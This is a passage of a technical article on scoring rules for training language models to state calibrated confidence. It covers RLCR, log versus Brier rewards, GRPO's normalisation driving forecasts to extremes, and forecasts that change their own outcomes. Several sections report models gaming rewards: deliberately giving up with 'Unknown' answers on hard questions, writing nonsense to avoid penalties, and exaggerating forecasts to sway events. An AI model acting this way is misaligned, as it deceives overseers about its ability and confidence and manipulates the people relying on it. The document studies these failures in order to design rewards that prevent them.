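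### When models learn to give up

Damani and colleagues also tried replacing the Brier score in RLCR with the log score. In an artificial task, the model saw up to five draws from a hidden distribution over five options and had to guess the next draw, or could give an invalid answer with 0% confidence. The chance of guessing right is rarely above 65%, so under the log score an invalid answer usually has a higher expected reward than a guess. The model learned to give invalid answers almost every time, and its accuracy was zero. With the Brier score, it kept guessing and was right 34% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.02.

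On HotpotQA, the log version did only slightly worse than the Brier version, with 59.5% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.07. Damani and colleagues saw no sign of deliberate failure. But every test question came with both relevant paragraphs, so this result can't show whether the model gave up on questions with missing paragraphs.

Tan and colleagues looked for such a reward by training Qwen2.5-3B with many different ones. They removed a step in the training algorithm that can itself distort confidence. They sorted the test questions by difficulty, which for HotpotQA depended on how many of the two relevant paragraphs were present, and sampled 16 answers to each question. The table gives the accuracy after training with each reward.

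| Reward | Big-Math, hardest third | DeepMath, hardest third | HotpotQA, both paragraphs | HotpotQA, one | HotpotQA, neither |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Point only | 32.3% | 41.9% | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Point + Brier (RLCR) | 31.2% | 39.8% | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Point + 2 × Brier | 31.9% | 0.0% | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Point + log | 27.5% | 0.0% | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
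| Point + 0.19 × log | 31.4% | 42.6% | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

The log score alone also reduced accuracy to almost zero everywhere. With a point for correctness and twice the Brier loss, the HotpotQA model lost 16% of its right answers when both paragraphs were present and 54% when neither was. A model that gives up mainly on questions it is likely to get wrong would show this pattern. By the end of training, such models sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. Models trained with a point for correctness and the log score lost more right answers, which also fits the theory. Under that reward, giving up gives a higher expected reward when the chance of success is below 65%, compared with 50% for twice the Brier loss.

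On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, both rewards reduced accuracy to zero at every level of difficulty. Training with a correctness-only reward gave about 40% to 50% accuracy, so giving up usually led to a higher reward than trying.

The algebra doesn't fully predict the results of training. The hardest third of Big-Math had a success rate of about 32%, well below the 50% needed to make trying worthwhile under the reward with twice the Brier loss, yet accuracy there hardly fell. Accuracy also fell little under either reward on the original HotpotQA, where no paragraphs were missing. A reward can favor failing without the training algorithm ever finding that strategy, and Tan and colleagues leave open what determines whether it does.

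A selective failure like this would be easy to miss. Accuracy on easy questions can improve during training while the model abandons the hard ones, so overall accuracy might still rise.

### Repairing the log score

Tan and colleagues' models stated their confidence as a whole number n from 0 to 100, which the reward treated as a probability of (n + ½)/101. The lowest possible probability was therefore 1/202, which gives a right answer a log loss of ln 202, or about 5.3. Multiplying the log loss by 1/ln 202, or about 0.19, reduces this loss to 1. A right answer also receives one point for correctness, so its total reward is never lower than a wrong answer's. With this scaling, accuracy stayed close to that of correctness-only training (last row of the table).

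The disadvantage is that scaling shrinks the rest of the log score by the same factor. At a confidence of 50%, the scaled log score has a weight of 0.75, compared with 2 for RLCR, so it penalises ordinary miscalibration less than half as much. This may explain why, with the scaled score, the model's average confidence fell only from 82% to 62% between the easiest and hardest thirds of Big-Math, while its accuracy fell from 95% to 31%. With the full log score, confidence fell from 77% to 33%, but the model also got fewer of the hard questions right. The Brier score needs no scaling to be safe with one point.

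### A quiz with the option to abstain

In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Adam Kalai and colleagues argued that evaluating models only for accuracy encourages them to make things up. They considered a quiz that awards 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, where t is a threshold chosen by the examiner. With t = 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. Answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above t, so this is the threshold loss from an earlier section, with abstaining in place of not acting.

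The model doesn't state a confidence in such a quiz, but it can in a mixture of quizzes. The model states a confidence c, then the examiner draws t at random and counts the answer only if c is above t. Averaging over t gives rewards f(c) and g(c) that depend on the stated confidence. Tan and colleagues prove that every reward that can't be gamed is a mixture of this kind plus fixed amounts for right and wrong answers, where the amount for right answers is at least as large as the amount for wrong ones.

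These mixtures give a concrete meaning to several familiar rewards:

| How the examiner chooses t | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always zero | 1 | 0 |
| Density 2(1 − t), so low thresholds are more likely | 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² |
| Every threshold equally likely | c | c + ln(1 − c) |

The top row is correctness-only training, in which wrong answers aren't penalized, so abstaining makes no sense. The middle row is exactly RLCR. In general, the density is (1 − t) times the weight function w(t). For the log score, the density is 1/t, whose integral diverges near zero, so no such quiz produces the log score.

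The mixture also shows why a model can't gain by failing on purpose. In each quiz, a model that answers only when its chance of being right is above t has an expected score of at least zero, and raising that chance never lowers the expected score. The same is therefore true of the average across quizzes.

A single threshold isn't enough to teach a model to state its exact confidence. Damani and colleagues trained one with rewards of 1 for a right answer, ½ for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. This sets a threshold of 50%, so the training rewarded the model only for judging whether its chance of being right was above or below that. When they later asked it for its confidence in its answers, its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, ten times RLCR's.

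Developers may want a model to abstain, for example when a wrong medical answer would do more harm than no answer. They can encourage this by giving fewer points for a right answer. Suppose a right answer earns λ points, the Brier loss is subtracted, and abstaining scores zero. A model that has probability p of being right, and honestly reports it, has an expected score of λp − p(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 1 − λ. If a right answer earns half a point, the model therefore scores best by abstaining whenever its chance of being right is below 50%.

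Tan and colleagues propose instead subtracting from each reward its own value at a chosen confidence τ. With RLCR's reward, an honest model would then expect (p − τ)² from trying, while failing with 0% confidence would earn τ², so trying is worthwhile only when p is above 2τ. They describe τ itself as the level below which abstaining is better, which isn't quite right, because setting τ to 30% would put that level at 60%.

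### Tilting a limited model

A small model can't always state its exact chance of being right, so the weight function affects which way it errs, as with the imperfect models in an earlier section. If the weight falls as the threshold rises, overstating the chance lowers the expected reward less than understating it by the same amount.

Tan and colleagues built a range of rewards on this principle, all scaled so that a correct answer stated with full confidence earns 1. The next table gives the penalty for stating 70% or 30% when the true chance of being correct is 50%, and the gap they measured between average confidence and accuracy on Big-Math.

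| Weight at threshold t, up to scale | Penalty for 70% | Penalty for 30% | Overconfidence on Big-Math |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero (point only) | 0 | 0 | 31.7 points |
| 1/(0.001 + t) | 0.005 | 0.009 | 18.3 points |
| 1/(0.25 + t) | 0.022 | 0.032 | 3.8 points |
| Constant (RLCR) | 0.040 | 0.040 | 2.4 points |
| 1/(1.25 − t) | 0.055 | 0.038 | −4.2 points |
| 1/(1 − t) | 0.055 | 0.032 | 0.5 points |

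Overconfidence mostly declines down the table, and Tan and colleagues found similar trends on other datasets and with two other small models. But the tilt may not fully explain this, because the rewards near the top also have much smaller penalties in both directions. The model was overconfident by 70 points before reinforcement learning began, so a weak penalty could have left it overconfident even without a tilt.

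The reward at the other end of the range, in the last row, also has a drawback. It corresponds to equally likely thresholds and can't be gamed, but accuracy on the easiest third of DeepMath was 33% with it, compared with 53% for correctness-only training and 51% for RLCR. One possible reason is that the model gains too little from being right. At a confidence of 20%, a right answer earns only 0.22 more than a wrong one, compared with 0.40 under RLCR and 1 under correctness-only training.

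RLCR has a milder form of the same problem. Raising the chance of success from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the expected reward under correctness-only training but only 0.0075 under RLCR, so RLCR gives a model little reward for improving on problems it nearly always gets wrong. Making a right answer worth more than one point would help, but honest confidence would then make up less of the total reward.

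### Later variations

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR to several answers at once, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier loss. With three answers, each right one adds a full point to the reward, but its Brier loss is divided by three, so the model has even less reason to answer wrongly on purpose than under RLCR.

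The test used medical cases in which several diagnoses could be correct. When the new model gave three diagnoses in one response, an average of 0.77 were correct. Three separate responses from an RLCR model contained an average of 0.65 correct diagnoses and took more than twice as much text. However, the new model's first diagnosis was correct only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the RLCR model's single answers.

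Whether RLCR preserves almost all accuracy seems to depend on the model. Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models on mathematics in *RL-ARC* and tested them on six sets of problems, including some from difficult competitions.

| Model | Correctness only | RLCR | RL-ARC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 66.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 56.5% |
| Llama-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 59.5% | 52.1% | 56.7% |

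RLCR lost 7.4 percentage points on the Llama model, although its incentives never favour a wrong answer. On the two Qwen models, Lee and Lee also tested a method based on Kalai and colleagues' abstention thresholds. It nearly matched RLCR's accuracy on these problems, and its calibration errors were within about 0.01 of RLCR's, as one might expect from rewards of the same family.

The paper's own method, RL-ARC, asks the model for its confidence that its reasoning is sound, as well as its confidence in its answer. The reward falls with the squared gap between the two confidences if the answer is right, and with the square of the confidence in the reasoning if it is wrong. RL-ARC had the lowest calibration error of the three methods on each model, at 0.15, 0.18 and 0.25, compared with 0.16, 0.22 and 0.29 for RLCR.

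But RL-ARC's reward isn't proper. If both extra penalties have the same weight as the Brier loss, a model with a 50% chance of being right maximizes its expected reward by stating 40% confidence in its answer and 20% in its reasoning. A smaller weight would reduce this distortion but not remove it. Some of RL-ARC's advantage may therefore come from rewarding understatement in models that would otherwise be overconfident.

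## When does training on a proper score still give miscalibrated or dishonest reports?

Tan and colleagues removed a step from their training algorithm, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), because the step can distort a model's confidence. Many developers keep it, and it can undo the effect of a proper reward. For a group of responses to the same question, GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and uses the result in place of the original reward.

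Subtracting the average reward does no harm when each reward depends only on the response and the outcome. The other responses' rewards then give no information about this response, so the average update keeps its direction and only shrinks a little. Dividing by the standard deviation can do harm because the standard deviation depends on the outcome.

### How dividing by the spread moves the target

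Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, and a model writes three responses with forecasts of 70%, 75% and 80%.

| Forecast | Brier loss if it happens | Brier loss if it doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70% | 0.090 | 0.490 |
| 75% | 0.063 | 0.563 |
| 80% | 0.040 | 0.640 |
| Spread | 0.020 | 0.061 |

Training pushes the forecasts up when the event happens and down when it doesn't. The pushes up are four times as common, but the pushes down are larger, and under a proper rule the two balance when the forecast is 80%. GRPO divides the pushes down by a number three times as large, which has the same effect as dividing each outcome's probability by its spread:

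(0.8/1) / (0.8/1 + 0.2/3) ≈ 0.92

So training now pushes the model towards 92%. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves this formula for any number of outcomes and any strictly proper score, assuming the group is large and all its responses use the same evidence. An earlier paper, *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025), derived an approximate version for yes-or-no events.

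Changing to another proper rule doesn't help. If the forecasts in a group are all close to q, the spread of their losses is proportional to the slope of the loss at q. That slope is (1 − q)w(q) if the event happens and q w(q) if it doesn't, where w is the rule's weight function. The weight cancels from the ratio, so for every smooth proper rule, the spread when the event doesn't happen is about q/(1 − q) times the spread when it does. Training therefore pushes the forecast toward the true odds multiplied by the model's current odds.

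This makes the error compound. If the true chance is 80% and the model already forecasts 80%, the target is odds of 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or 94%. Once the model forecasts 94%, the target is 4 × 16 = 64 to 1, or over 98%. Forecasts drift towards 100% for events with a chance above 50% and towards 0% for events with a chance below 50%.

After the division, a "yes" pushes the forecasts up exactly as hard as a "no" pushes them down, so the forecasts always move toward the more common outcome. Although the developer chose a proper score, the model has the same incentive as it would under absolute error, which isn't proper.

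### Overconfidence in experiments

Bereket and Leskovec first tested this on artificial data. They sorted 10,000 yes-or-no questions into 20 categories, each with its own random chance of "yes", and trained a very simple model to state a probability between 1% and 99% for each category. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to predict the results of experiments on whether suppressing one gene in a cell strongly affects a given pattern of activity in other genes. The reward was the log score in both cases.

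| Algorithm | Calibration error, artificial data | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, genes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

RLOO and PPO, two other common algorithms, don't divide by the group's spread. On the artificial data, GRPO predicted 99% for every category with a chance above 50% and 1% for every category with a chance below 50%. If chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, those above 50% average 75%, so this behaviour should produce a calibration error of about 0.24.

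Accuracy hardly changed, because it depends only on which side of 50% a forecast falls, so a developer who tracked accuracy alone would miss the problem. The GRPO model's score on held-out gene data began to fall early in training, so stopping early would probably have given a smaller error. Bereket and Leskovec continued training to see where the score would end up.

They analysed the Brier score but did not train a model on it. ALPHABET includes that training. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, on 1,028 earlier Polymarket events, with the same kind of news search. They used the Brier and log scores as rewards, each with and without the division, and tested all four versions on the 230 events in Forecast-Dojo, the test from an earlier section that they also built.

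| Reward | Divides by spread | Brier score | Log loss | Malformed answers, of 3,188 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brier | Yes | 0.763 | 2.01 | 121 |
| Brier | No | 0.673 | 1.52 | 3 |
| Log | Yes | 0.779 | 2.13 | 10 |
| Log | No | 0.687 | 1.54 | 13 |

The Brier scores add up squared errors over all the outcomes, so lower is better. The untrained model scored 0.731. Giving every outcome the same probability would have scored 0.771, and the version trained on the log score with the division did worse than that.

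Malformed answers account for more than half of the gap between the first two rows. Each one counts as a Brier score of 2, and without them the first row's average would be about 0.71. But the version without the division still scored significantly better on forecasts where both versions gave valid answers. Accuracy didn't differ significantly under either reward. Calibration suffered much more than the models' ability to tell likely outcomes from unlikely ones.

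In these runs the division made forecasts too extreme, though the formula allows other distortions. If the true chance is 80% but the model's forecasts cluster around 20%, the target odds are 4 × 1/4 = 1, or a 50% chance, so the forecasts improve at first. With several outcomes, the division can also move probability from one unlikely outcome to another. The theorem covers only part of what happens in practice, because responses in the same group usually draw on different searches and articles.

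### What the proper reward taught the model

Without the division, and with more training, the best version of ALPHABET reached a Brier score of 0.626 and raised accuracy from 41.6% to 50.5%. To find out what the model had learned, Ye and colleagues had several models forecast from the articles it had found and, separately, from those the untrained model had found. Every model did better with the trained model's articles, by 0.011 to 0.016. Given the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06, so it had learned much more about turning evidence into probabilities than about finding evidence.

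Rewarding the model for forecasts on several dates per event instead of one improved the Brier score from 0.668 to 0.626. Letting the model carry notes from one date to the next didn't help, perhaps because the reward for each forecast wasn't credited to the earlier notes behind it.

If a model outputs its probabilities directly, instead of writing them after a stretch of reasoning, a developer who knows the right answers can train it by gradient descent on the score, without reinforcement learning. In *Narrow Decision Models*, Antunes, Schmith and colleagues (2026) use this method to train a small model that routes court documents, with the log score plus a quadratic score.

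One reinforcement method picks an option at random according to the model's probabilities. The reward is 1 minus the option's probability if the option is right, and the negative of that probability if it is wrong. On average, the resulting update is exactly half the one from training directly on the Brier score, so both methods have the same optimum, but random sampling makes the reinforcement method noisier. The reinforcement method is more useful when the developer learns only whether the chosen option was right.

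### When responses in a group affect each other's rewards

Subtracting the average can also do harm if a response's reward depends on the rest of its group, as it does when a model expresses a probability through how often it gives each answer. Suppose 60% of a country's adults would answer "yes" to a survey question, and a model should answer as a random adult would. A suitable reward for an answer is twice the share of adults who would give it, minus the fraction of the group's other responses that match it. The average reward is highest when the model gives each answer as often as the population would, and it falls below that maximum by the squared distance between the two distributions, which is the Brier divergence.

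In a group of two, each response earns 0.2 if both are "yes" and −0.2 if both are "no". If they differ, "yes" earns 1.2 and "no" earns 0.8. GRPO compares responses only within a group, so matching pairs give no learning signal and mixed pairs always favour "yes". The model ends up answering "yes" every time.

Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, work out where training should settle for groups of any size. For this example, their formula gives:

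| Responses per group | Final share of "yes" |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 100% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 8 | 73% |
| Very many | 70% |

Larger groups never bring the share down to 60%. Each response affects its own reward and the rewards of the others in its group, and the right update adds up all these effects. Subtracting the group average reverses the sign of the effect on the others, so training favors responses that beat the rest of their group. Gao and colleagues' correction, Team-GRPO, credits each response with its effect on the group's average reward.

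A model with nine billion parameters was trained on real surveys from many countries. With groups of two, GRPO raised the average squared distance from people's answers from 0.20 to 0.49, while Team-GRPO lowered it to 0.08. With groups of eight, GRPO lowered it only to 0.18. Dividing by the spread of rewards in each group made little difference in these tests. A model that states a probability and gets an ordinary proper score doesn't have this problem, because its reward doesn't depend on the other responses.

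### Floors and malformed answers

Developers who use the log score have to limit its penalty, and how they do so can affect whether the score stays proper. Ye and colleagues count any probability below 0.1% as 0.1% if that outcome happens, so the loss is never more than 6.9. They point out that this makes the score improper. Suppose someone believes an event has a 0.05% chance. If the event happens, they lose 6.9 whether they report 0.05% or zero, and if it doesn't, they lose slightly less by reporting zero.

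The incentive to report zero extends a little above the floor. For a yes-or-no event, reporting zero gives the lowest expected loss whenever the believed probability is below about 0.27%. But it never lowers expected loss by more than about 0.001, so the effect on training is probably small.

Clipping the forecast itself to between 0.1% and 99.9% is better because all reports below 0.1% then get the same score, which leaves the rule proper but not strictly proper. Bereket and Leskovec avoid the problem by accepting only whole percentages from 1 to 99.

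Models also sometimes give no usable probability, and the developer has to choose a loss for those responses. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the worst possible Brier loss, 1, in training and 0.25 when evaluating the finished model. A 50% forecast always gets a loss of 0.25.

Assigning a Brier loss of 0.25 for failing to answer would be risky in training. An honest forecaster never expects to lose more than 0.25 on a yes-or-no question, so it would gain nothing by failing to answer. But a model that says 90% when the chance is 60% expects to lose 0.33, so it could improve its reward by writing nonsense instead of becoming less confident. With eight equally likely outcomes, even a forecaster that reports the true probabilities expects to lose 0.875, and would do far better by failing to answer.

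A separate penalty for bad formatting doesn't change which forecast is best, as long as the model can format any forecast correctly. Ye and colleagues prove this for their own penalties, which check, for example, whether the probabilities add up to about 1.

### Training on real events

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang et al., 2025) lists the noisiness of rewards from real events among the main obstacles to training forecasters. If an event has a 60% chance, a forecast of 70% gets a better Brier score than the correct forecast whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time. It takes about 380 such questions before the correct forecast's average advantage is twice its standard error. Training therefore depends on occasional large penalties to outweigh many small rewards for the wrong forecast, and dividing rewards by their spread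 shrinks those penalties in particular.

Turtel and colleagues saw the result in a 14-billion-parameter model they trained on 10,000 Polymarket questions with the Brier score. After ordinary GRPO, 39.3% of its forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without the division. One question asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference. In the GRPO model's reasoning, the probability was "extremely low, almost zero", but its forecast was exactly zero.

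Removing the division also made the model sometimes switch between English and Chinese or write broken sentences. Turtel and colleagues therefore penalized gibberish, foreign text and missing explanations in a larger run with 100,000 extra computer-generated questions. In that run, 13.1% of forecasts were extreme, but the data had changed as well as the penalties. Extreme forecasts also aren't necessarily mistakes, since some questions are almost settled.

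Scores on 1,265 later questions give a better idea of quality:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| GRPO without the division | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

ReMax is another algorithm that doesn't divide by the spread. Both trained models used the larger set of questions and scored better than o1, a leading model at the time, although GRPO's lead over o1 in Brier score wasn't statistically significant. Market prices still scored much better than either trained model.

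Turtel and colleagues showed their model each question only once, in date order. When they repeated questions, the model in effect learned the answers. A proper score rewards certainty about an outcome the model has memorized, so the model becomes more confident without getting better at forecasting.

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models on questions that haven't been resolved yet. Every evening the system collects about 500 questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. Three small models search the web and make forecasts. A day later the system looks up the outcomes and trains the models using GRPO, with the negative of the Brier loss as the reward and −1 for an invalid answer. Over eight days, the models' accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved. The run was short,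 with roughly 2,600 scored questions per model, so it doesn't show how well calibrated the models would be after long training.

Live questions bring a different risk because the system discarded those whose outcomes it couldn't find in time, 36% on average. This is harmless if "yes" and "no" outcomes are equally likely to go missing. But if the system found 80% of the "yes" outcomes and only 60% of the "no" outcomes, events with a 50% chance would appear to happen 57% of the time, and a model trained on a proper score would learn to forecast 57%. The multiplier for storms in an earlier section distorts forecasts in the same way.

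### Forecasts that change the outcome

None of these forecasters could affect the events they predicted, but a published forecast sometimes can. If a central bank predicts high inflation, for example, people may rush to buy things before prices rise, which pushes prices up. Such a forecaster can improve its score by making events easier to predict, much like a model that picks an answer to suit its stated confidence.

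Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studies this with a simple model. An event has a chance p to begin with, and a forecast of q moves it a fraction α of the way towards q. The new chance is

φ(q) = αq + (1 − α)p

The expected Brier loss is q² − 2qφ(q) + φ(q). If α is below ½, this is lowest at

q = p + α(2p − 1)/(2 − 4α)

or at 0 or 1 if the formula goes beyond them. Forecasts above 50% are therefore too high and those below 50% are too low. The log score has no such simple formula, but the best report is easy to find numerically. These are the results when p is 70%:

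| Influence α | Best report, Brier | Resulting chance | Best report, log | Resulting chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 72.5% | 70.3% | 72.1% | 70.2% |
| 0.2 | 76.7% | 71.3% | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| 0.3 | 85.0% | 74.5% | 79.5% | 72.8% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 82.0% | 84.8% | 75.9% |

A forecaster who said 70% would be exactly right, because the chance would stay at 70%. In this model, the log score always leads to less exaggeration than the Brier score, especially near 0% and 100%. If p is 95% and α is only 0.1, the best report is 100% under Brier and about 96% under log.

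Chan considers auditing forecasters and fining those caught misreporting, where the chance of being caught grows with the square of the misreport. Under a strictly proper rule, no fine is large enough to make honesty exactly optimal unless p is 0%, 50% or 100%. Otherwise, the gain from a small enough misreport exceeds the expected fine, because the gain is proportional to the misreport and the expected fine is proportional to its square.

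Audits also change which rule works better. With α = 0.5 and a fine of 1, a forecaster who believes 70% reports 80% under the Brier score and about 85% under the log score, but one who believes 95% reports 100% under Brier and about 99% under log. Chan proposes paying a fixed salary and relying on audits alone. But an auditor would need to know the true probability, and Chan admits it is unclear how to fine an algorithm.

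### Looking for a forecast that stays true

In Chan's second model, confident forecasts make events less predictable. For example, a forecast that a candidate will win easily may keep their supporters at home. If the candidate starts with a 90% chance, publishing a forecast of 90% lowers the chance to 64%, so the forecast is no longer accurate. A forecast of 78% would be accurate, because publishing it changes the chance to 78%.

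Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues call such a forecast a *fixed point*, and in 2023 they proved that proper rules generally don't make it the best report. The forecaster in this example does best under the Brier score by reporting 70%, which gives the candidate an 83% chance.

The reason is that raising a report slightly has two effects on the expected reward. It changes the chance of the event by φ′(q), which is worth φ′(q)B(q), where B(q) is how much more the rule pays if the event happens than if it doesn't. It also makes the report more or less accurate, which is worth w(q)(φ(q) − q). At the best report between 0 and 1 these add up to zero, so

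q − φ(q) = φ′(q)B(q)/w(q)

To get accurate reports, the payer therefore needs B(q) to be small compared with w(q). Since w is the slope of B, an exponential works well. If B(q) = e^(kq), then w(q) = k e^(kq), and the error is at most 1/k times the largest absolute value of φ′. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that scoring rules for yes-or-no events can bring the best report arbitrarily close to a fixed point if the forecaster's influence is limited. They also prove that this is impossible with three or more outcomes.

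Accuracy of this kind requires very uneven weights. In the election example, k = 10 reduces the error from 13 percentage points to 7.5, and k = 50 reduces it to under 2. Even at k = 10, the weight at 100% is 22,000 times the weight at 0%, so errors in low forecasts barely affect the score.

The exponential rule also gives higher scores when the event happens, which matters if there are several fixed points. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the forecast is 5%, and a 90% chance if the forecast is 90%, because customers withdraw their money. Either forecast would be accurate. The 5% forecast has the better expected Brier score because it is closer to certainty, but the 90% forecast has the better expected score under the exponential rule. Asking for the probability that the bank survives would reverse the exponential rule's ranking.

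Another remedy is to stop rewarding the forecaster for its influence. Oesterheld and colleagues consider forecasters who treat the chance of the event as given when they choose a report. Such a forecaster has no incentive to change its report only at a fixed point, where the report equals the chance it produces. One way to find a fixed point is to repeatedly set the forecast to the chance that the last one produced. In the election example, this gives 90%, 64%, 87%, 68%, 85% and so on, slowly approaching 78%.

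GRPO may have a similar effect. Suppose a developer publishes the average of a group's forecasts and scores them all against the same outcome. A response that makes the event more predictable raises the other responses' scores about as much as its own, provided their forecasts are similar. Subtracting the group's average reward removes most of the benefit, so the same comparison within the group that ruined the survey answers would discourage manipulation here.

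Chan also cites work by Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke on AI systems that only answer questions. In their design, the system sometimes hides its answer from everyone and gets a score only when it does. It then has no reason to influence anything, and an ordinary proper rule makes honesty optimal. But the system forecasts what will happen if nobody reads its answer. In the election example, it would correctly say 90%, but if people read that forecast, the candidate's chance would be 64%.
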